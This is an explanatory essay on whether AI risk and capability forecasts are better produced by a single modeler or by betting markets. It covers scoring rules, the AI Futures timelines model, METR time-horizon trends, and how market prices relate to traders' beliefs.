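# Should AI risk forecasts come from a single modeler or from many competing bettors?

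## How a probability is quoted and scored

AI forecasting puts numbers, usually probabilities, on what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and at what risk. These forecasts can come from several kinds of source. A single modeler is one expert, team, laboratory or language model that produces a probability from its own reasoning or model. Competing bettors are many traders who stake money or points against each other and whose trades set the probability. In a scored panel, each member gives a probability and is scored for accuracy, and a formula (often the median) combines their answers without any trading.

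These sources can disagree widely about the same event. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had since solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The panel's median expert answered 20.4%, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Its median superforecaster (a person selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) answered 20.5%. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster FRI interviewed, answered 40%. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away.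 On Manifold, where people trade play money, the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) stood at 26.5% in June 2026, but it had only 17 forecasters and stricter wording, since the AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

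Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, confirmed that it is correct. But FRI's question depends on the Clay Institute's verdict, and Mayland had read the institute's rules. They require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Formal verification alone is not enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). So the question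 cannot be ruled a yes before late 2028. The Poincaré proof took seven years from publication to the institute's approval, and at that pace the Riemann proof would miss the 2030 deadline.

A reader choosing among 20%, 26%, 31% and 40% therefore needs to know the exact wording of the question, who rules on it, and the date of the quote. Mowshowitz relays that a real-money price on whether P versus NP, another of the seven problems, would be resolved before 2028 went from 5% to over 50% in about a week. The reader also needs to know how the source arrived at its number, what it stood to lose by being wrong, and how it scored on similar earlier questions.

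### Four kinds of AI forecast

AI forecasts differ greatly in how soon and how cleanly anyone can check them. Benchmark scores are the easiest to check. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of human expert effort) that the model completes at a given success rate. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

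Dates of capabilities are harder, mostly because somebody has to define the capability. The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), acting as a single modeler, give a far earlier date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. In April 2026, a market on the trading site Solflare, *When will OpenAI achieve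 AGI?*, had a price of 44% for "before 2030". That market pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, so the price depends as much on whether OpenAI will make the announcement as on what its systems can do. The three forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

A third group of questions covers risk levels and incidents. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%. Panelists also forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report, and gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. How these questions resolve also depends on their exact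 wording. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the order did not count because the models had already been released.

The last kind is catastrophe, which FRI defines as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such an event from AI at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it progresses slowly. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like these, so any trust in the numbers has to rest on something other than past accuracy.

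### Who sets the number

Betting offers the longest experience with quoted probabilities, and it has two main designs. A dealer, such as a bookmaker, sets the price and takes the other side of every bet. On an exchange, traders bet against each other and the operator takes no side. The exchange's order book lists open offers and the money available at each price. The trader who posts an offer is called the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker.

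In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the economist Whelan (2026) follows a bet on a football match between Germany and Italy through Betfair, the largest betting exchange. Jim backs Italy at decimal odds of 4.3, so a £1 stake returns £4.30, including the stake, if Italy win. Another customer, Alice, made the offer, so she is the maker and Jim, who accepts it, is the taker. Betfair takes £1 from Jim and £3.30 from Alice, holds the £4.30 until the match ends, and pays it to whichever of them was right, minus a commission of about 2% on the winnings. Only about £135 was on offer at 4.3. Once takers use that up, the best remaining odds are 4.2, so the price moves without any official changing it.

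Prediction markets such as Kalshi quote prices between 1 and 99 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 31 cents is read as a 31% probability. A scored panel has no order book. A member who thinks the median is too low can only submit a higher number, which counts once however sure the member is, whereas a trader who is sure can stake more.

A bookmaker resembles a single modeler because one party publishes an estimate, and customers who disagree can only choose whether to bet at that price. An exchange is more like a crowd, since its price comes from bets between many people who disagree. Whelan (2026), in *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets*, gives a simplified example in which everyone bets one unit. Suppose the median trader thinks a team has a 50% chance of winning and the odds start at 3. Everyone who puts the chance above one third wants to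 back the team. That is more than half of the traders, so there are too few people to bet against them. Backers then accept shorter odds until the two sides balance at odds of 2, which imply the median trader's 50%. The comparison with AI forecasting is imperfect because bookmakers set prices for profit, while many AI forecasters stake nothing. Whether exchanges have been more accurate than bookmakers is an empirical question.

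### From odds to probabilities

A bet at decimal odds *D* breaks even on average when the probability of winning, times *D*, equals one. The quoted probability is therefore 1/*D*. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds on which of three laboratories will top some ranking at the end of the year:

| Outcome | Decimal odds | 1 / odds | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.483 |
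| Laboratory B | 3.50 | 0.286 | 0.276 |
| Laboratory C | 4.00 | 0.250 | 0.241 |
| Sum | | 1.036 | 1.000 |

One of the three must win, so real probabilities would sum to one. The excess of 0.036 is called the overround. A customer who stakes 50p on A, 28.6p on B and 25p on C spends about £1.036 and gets back £1 whichever one wins, and the bookmaker keeps the difference. Dividing each figure by 1.036 removes the overround and gives the last column.

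That division assumes that bookmakers spread their margin proportionally across the outcomes, which they often don't. For England against Serbia in November 2025, Whelan found bookmakers' margins between 4.7% and 8.5%, against 1.6% on Betfair after commission. Bookmakers and Betfair offered about the same odds on England, the favourite. On Serbia, the bookmakers averaged 10.25 and Betfair paid 13.7, implying probabilities of 9.8% and 7.3%. Scaling the bookmakers' figure down by even the largest of those margins leaves it at about 9%. Rescaled odds are therefore least reliable for unlikely outcomes, which are the subject of many of the most worrying AI questions.

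An exchange shows two prices for an outcome, one for backing it and one for laying it (betting against it). The midpoint is the sensible figure to convert to a probability. Whelan's simplest model assumes that the makers, who post the odds, know the true probability *p*, though that knowledge is in doubt with AI. To break even after a commission *c*, they offer backers 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/*p* and layers 1 + (1 − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *c*)). With *p* at 0.25 and a 2% commission, the two prices are 3.94 and 4.06. Their average is within a thousandth of 4.00, which converts back to 25%.

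### Calibration and the Brier score

Once questions resolve, forecasts can be judged by their calibration and their Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

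Good calibration does not guarantee a good score. Take three questions, of which only the first comes out yes:

| | Outcome | First forecaster | Squared gap | Second forecaster | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.7 | 0.090 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Brier score | | | 0.222 | | 0.047 |

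The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since one in three of the events happened. The second isn't, because the only event at 70% happened and the events at 20% and 10% didn't. Yet the second forecaster's score is about a fifth as large because, unlike the first, the second gave a higher probability to the event that happened than to those that didn't.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) splits the score into three parts: the calibration error, a credit for telling cases apart, and the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which here is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. The credit is subtracted from the other two. Statisticians call it "resolution", a term unrelated here to the ruling on a question. The first forecaster has no calibration error and no credit, and so scores 0.222. The second has an error of 0.047 and a credit of 0.222, which cancels the uncertainty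 and leaves a score of 0.047. Sharper forecasts improve the score only when they point the right way. If the second forecaster had put 0.2 on the first question and 0.7 on the second, the score would have been 0.38, much worse than answering 50% throughout. With only three questions, luck could easily produce either result.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. That is the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. (They treat higher scores as better. Most recent work does the reverse, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.) The Brier score is strictly proper, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but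 states *q*. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second term penalizes any difference between the stated probability *q* and the believed probability *p*, and is zero only when the two are equal. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 30% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 10% raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% raises it to 0.30.

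*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists "absolute loss" beside the Brier score. This rule uses the gap between the forecast and the outcome without squaring it, which rewards forecasters for rounding their beliefs to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect a loss of 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%.

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It separates confident misses more than the Brier score does. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast by Claude, made at about the time the Riemann proof came out, that gave 0.05% to a proof within a 40-day window. Counted as a miss, that forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.999, hardly more than the 0.990 for a forecast of 0.5%. The logarithmic penalties are 7.6 and 5.3. A reader who cares about rare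 disasters may well prefer the logarithmic score because it distinguishes more between two such forecasts.

Neither rule can fix a question whose wording misses what people wanted to know. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also reports a median expert forecast of 10% on a question about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. Mayland said 2%, because the two-year wait made a yes almost impossible, and was pleased to have found a detail that would "reflect well on my Brier score eventually". The question is heading for a no, which would give the 2% forecast a score of 0.0004 and the 10% forecast a score of 0.01. Had FRI asked whether a correct proof would exist by then, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81.

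## The case for a single modeler

FRI's panelists had to answer the Millennium Prize question as FRI had worded it. A reader who wants a forecast of something slightly different has to wait for another survey or hope that a market lists it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A single modeler can answer almost any question the same day. Alexander is thinking of language models, but a researcher with a working simulation has the same advantage.

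A single modeler can also keep many answers consistent with each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by a research group that forecasts AI milestones, mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics that shows how badly a group can fail at this. The academics' median date for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, but their median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second should come 69 years after the first. In a simulation, each run produces a whole history, and the dates within it have to fit together. In the project's runs, when AI automates coding early, it also tends to reach superintelligence faster afterwards, because related parameters govern both. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, isn't sure this link is right, but others can see it in the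 model and dispute it.

Explicit assumptions also let readers see why a forecast changed. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons. New models had kept to the faster recent trend in METR's time horizon, so he cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years of work to one. A reader who accepts the first change but not the second can restore the three-year requirement on the project's website and get a different date.

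A modeler also has the advantage of being able to use private information without publishing it, but readers then can't inspect part of the forecast. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote in December 2025 that he had some private information and that it pointed towards shorter timelines.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the August 2026 version, which they reused for their November forecasts. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

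The model's inputs are projections of the leading company's computing power and human workforce. Researchers use some of that computing power for experiments, and their work makes AI software more efficient, with diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find. Multiplying software efficiency by the computing power used in training gives "effective compute", the model's measure of how capable AI is. More capable AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments ("research taste"). That speeds up research, which raises effective compute again.

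Lifland and colleagues still have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Originally they relied only on METR's time horizon. They extrapolate the horizon against effective compute rather than calendar time, so a chip shortage slows its growth and automated research speeds it up. The forecaster then guesses what horizon an automated coder would have. They now think this method has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would.

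In August they therefore added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecaster supplies today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates when AI could do all the coding. Each forecaster then weights the three methods and mixes the results.

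Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to think of experiments and run them. In a July analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses a standard formula from economics, similar to the one the project assumes for labour and computing power. Research output is *Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1 − β), where *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is everything else, and β is the share of time researchers spend coding. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *u* and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of *u*^β. If researchers spend half their time coding, a twentyfold coding speed-up makes research about 4.5 times as fast.

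Nearly every number here is uncertain, so the program draws a value for each parameter from a range, runs the simulation, and repeats. The dates from all the runs form a distribution. Each forecaster then adjusts it for things the model leaves out. In August the final forecasts for the automated coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
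| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. They use the same model, yet their medians span more than two years and their 90% dates span forty. Some of this spread comes from different parameters and some from the final adjustments. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

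The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That seems only partly reasonable, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

### From a doubling time to a date

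A much simpler forecast needs only a starting point, a target and a doubling time. The starting point can be Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success, from April 2026. The target can be Kokotajlo's requirement of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours. Getting from 3.1 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/3.1), or about 9.3 doublings.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the 50% success horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table below assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast. The last row uses Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months.

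| Doubling time | One year of work | Three years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 210 days | August 2031 | July 2032 |
| 185 days | December 2030 | October 2031 |
| 135 days | September 2029 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | May 2029 | November 2029 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays the one-year date by more than nine months. Tripling the required horizon matters less and delays it by six to eleven months. These dates don't account for automated research, which would make them earlier, or for a slowdown in computing power, which would make them later.

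The same arithmetic works for coding uplift, except that the uplift minus one is what doubles (an uplift of 1 means no speed-up). Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess over one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. The starting value matters at least as much. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, and starting from that value gives September 2027 at five months per doubling. Starting from 1.04, a figure from a METR study that Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound, gives spring 2030 at the same rate.

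The growth rate in METR's trend matters more for dating a milestone than the horizons themselves, and it held up well when ErnestScribbler (2026) tested it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at Kokotajlo's rate.

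A second, less comforting check comes from Fithian (2026), who analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A historical trend that runs through that range mixes easy doublings with hard ones.

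Measurement is also getting worse for the longest tasks, where forecasters need it most. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviews a forecast she made in January, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, to allow for a recent acceleration. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. She concluded that she had been much too conservative, but with an interval that wide, the size of her error is unclear. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that capabilities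 are still getting harder to measure.

### What six weeks of delay are worth

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by six weeks. Amodei (2026) thinks developers' choices change the probability of an AI disaster, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he rejects the idea that it is fixed. This raises the question of how much the delay changed that probability.

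Lifland (2026) gave an estimate the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company is holding back one training run while its other research continues. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

Lifland could also compare the delay with other policies, because the August version of the model simulates the training of the leading system. Anthropic had said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei's suggested legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay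 the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

Only a model had answered this question, and bettors would struggle with it no matter how much time they had. Nobody will observe when dangerous capabilities would have arrived without the delay, so nobody could settle the bets or check Lifland's estimate of two to three days. The ranking of the policies is probably more trustworthy than the figures, since an error in an input such as the overall pace of progress would affect all the figures. But if the model understates how much research depends on having a newly pretrained system, the six-week delay has a larger effect than estimated, and the ranking could be wrong too.

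### How a laboratory judges its own risk

AI laboratories also forecast risk, though not always as probabilities. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines in advance the conditions that count as a higher level of risk. One is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the test for this condition in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026.

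The company first has to estimate how fast AI capabilities are improving and compare that with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If progress is twice as fast, or the company expects it to be, it then asks whether automated research could plausibly explain the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Both steps require judgment. The test also requires forecasting, because an expected acceleration can meet the threshold before it happens.

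In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company had already met it. Her main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff had extensive access inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

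Private information is most valuable in cases like this, where no outsider could have worked out the answer from public data. The drawback is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

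Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers one such alternative, an increase in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. METR had ruled out training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but not experiment compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli also distrusts the staff's estimates of their own speed-up, which reached twelvefold in an informal poll in October. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much staff or computing power they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3. The two laboratories may differ, but a gap that large suggests that the answers depend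 heavily on how the question is worded.

Anthropic's phrase "may imminently meet" is harder to evaluate than any of these numbers. It gives neither a probability nor a date, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Anthropic also sells the models it was judging.

### The form of the model

The main objection to explicit models is that the modeler's choice of equations can determine the answer before any data come in. In June 2025, the blogger titotal raised this objection at length to the timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project had published that April. The central complaint was about "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

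Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for all doublings is then

*T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T*.

If *T* is five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its value today. Starting from one hour, it reaches a year of work in about 34 months. If the true starting point were a thousand times lower, at under four seconds, it would take about 44 months. A thousandfold error in the data would therefore move the date by about ten months, compared with 50 months under ordinary exponential growth. titotal argued that neither the data nor the authors' reasoning justified such a powerful assumption, and also criticized the way the model filled in the speed-up from partly automated research.

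The authors defend the curve because they expect AI to eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which would mean the horizon goes to infinity at some point. This supports some upward bend, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is. In his reply to titotal, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about method.

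The project then replaced the model in December 2025. With Lifland's median parameters, the date for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before full coding automation | 2 years later |
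| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

The first row is close to titotal's second complaint. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, an assumption its developers hadn't realized they were making, and had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up. The project says improving the model changed its views more than the new evidence did, which largely concedes titotal's objection.

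Superexponential growth remained the default, though users can now switch it off. When Kokotajlo did so in December, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. The switch to coding uplift in August 2026 was partly a response to this sensitivity, because an uplift forecast depends much less on how sharply the growth curve bends.

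Other modelers can reach different dates from similar trends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. A simpler model is easier to check and has fewer places for mistakes, but it can leave out something important.

An explicit model is much easier to criticize than a panel's median. The modelers had published their assumptions, which allowed titotal to find these problems. They have also kept testing their scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

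METR's report on Anthropic then revealed an error in the other direction. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report implied AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

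This filtering can correct the parameters, but every remaining history still has the same structure. Tadepalli points to one part of that structure that METR's evidence cannot test. The model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as one more problem for AI research to solve. People who expect slower progress often think this step depends on collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research might not speed up much.

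## The case for competing bettors

Tadepalli can criticize the AI Futures Model in public, but its forecast changes only if the modelers accept the criticism. In a betting market, a critic can change the forecast without persuading anyone. If a contract on an AI milestone costs 50 cents and the critic thinks it is worth 20, they can bet against it, and their bets push the price down. They make money if they were right and lose money if they were wrong, which should discourage people from moving a price that was already good.

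The same reward gives people a reason to look for information that others lack and to reveal it, since they can profit only by trading and their trades move the price. A trader with Kokotajlo's private information could buy contracts on early dates, and the price would reflect some of that information without anyone publishing a secret, though insider trading brings its own problems.

Weather is a hard test for this argument because the official forecasts are very good. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi's markets on the next day's high temperature in seven American cities. Each market is a set of contracts, such as "82–83°F" and "90°F or higher", whose prices together give a probability distribution. In six of the cities, the market forecast beat the most accurate public one, the National Blend of Models.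 Across all seven, the market's root-mean-square error was already about 10% smaller after the first hour of trading. When the two forecasts differed, the official one later moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it, so the traders weren't just copying the official forecast.

The bettors could, however, read every official forecast before betting, so Crosier's result shows that bettors can improve on good models but doesn't show that they could do without them. Temperature markets also resolve every day, which gives traders far more practice than AI questions do.

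On interest rates, the bettors' advantage is mostly speed. Katz, quoted in Fortune (2026), considers Kalshi's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions about as good as surveys but much quicker to reflect news. The New York Fed surveys bond dealers only every six weeks. Katz also attributes much of Kalshi's edge in accuracy to a single meeting, in September 2024, which is weak evidence that its forecasts are generally better. But speed matters a lot for AI. FRI's panel made its 20% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem more than a year before the Riemann proof, and a survey's forecasts can't change until someone runs it again.

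### How beliefs become a price

It isn't obvious that a price is a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derive a link between the two from an assumption about how much people bet. They suppose that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their money is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Such traders never risk everything on an uncertain event. Take a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens and costs *p*. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* will buy

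*x* = *y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

contracts, and a negative number means selling. The size of the bet is proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price. Every contract bought needs a seller, so the *x*'s of all traders must sum to zero. That happens at only one price:

*p* = Σ*yq* / Σ*y*.

This is the average belief, weighted by wealth.

Suppose one trader has $900 and puts the probability of an AI milestone at 10%, while another has $100 and puts it at 60%. The market price is the average of their estimates weighted by money, (900 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.60)/1,000, or 15%. An unweighted average would be 35%. At 15 cents, the second trader wants to buy about 353 contracts, for $53, and the first wants to sell the same number.

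Weighting by wealth makes sense only if richer traders tend to be better forecasters. Money won on earlier forecasts is evidence of skill at forecasting AI, unlike a fortune made in property. In the two-trader example, if the milestone happens, the sceptic is left with $600 and the optimist has $400. If they then disagree in the same way about a second, similar question, the price will be 30% instead of 15%. If that milestone happens too, the sceptic will have $200 and the optimist $800, and the price on a third such question will be 50%. If the first milestone doesn't happen, the optimist's $100 falls to $47 and the next price is about 12%.

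When a question resolves, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave to the actual outcome and divided by the price of that outcome. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating confidence in competing hypotheses, with money in place of confidence. Nobody has to decide which trader deserves more trust. If such milestones happen 60% of the time, the optimist will typically catch up with the sceptic after about three questions. Three benchmark questions might resolve within a year, but three questions about the arrival of AGI would take far too long for the winners' wealth to guide anyone.

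### What if traders bet everything?

The relationship between a market's price and its traders' beliefs depends on how much they bet. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) questioned reading a price as a probability and found that, under his assumptions, it gives only a range of probabilities. His traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected profit. Each has a fixed budget, unrelated to their beliefs, and stakes all of it on whichever side looks better, however small the advantage.

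At a price *p*, everyone who believes the probability is higher buys "yes" contracts at *p* each, and everyone who believes it is lower buys "no" contracts at 1 − *p*. The market has equal numbers of both, so the "yes" side contributes a share *p* of all the money. Because budgets don't depend on beliefs, a share *p* of the traders must have beliefs above *p*. At 50% the price is the median belief, as in Whelan's example with equal bets. At other prices it generally matches neither the median nor the mean.

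On Manski's assumptions, a price of *p* means that a share *p* of traders put the event's probability above *p*, but it doesn't show how far above. The traders' mean belief is lowest if that share are only just above the price and everyone else is at zero, which gives *p*². It is highest if that share are certain the event will happen and everyone else is just below the price, which gives *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p* − *p*². In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by June 2003 cost 75 cents, so the traders' mean belief could have been anything from 56% to 94%.

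Manski points out that the range is narrowest, in percentage points, for prices near zero or one. This is less reassuring for rare disasters, because a price of 5% is consistent with a mean belief as low as 0.25% or as high as 9.75%, a 39-fold difference.

The two traders from before would also reach a different price if they bet this way. The optimist would stake the whole $100, which buys 1,000 contracts at 10 cents, and the sceptic's $900 would exactly cover the other side. The price would be 10%, although neither trader's beliefs or wealth had changed.

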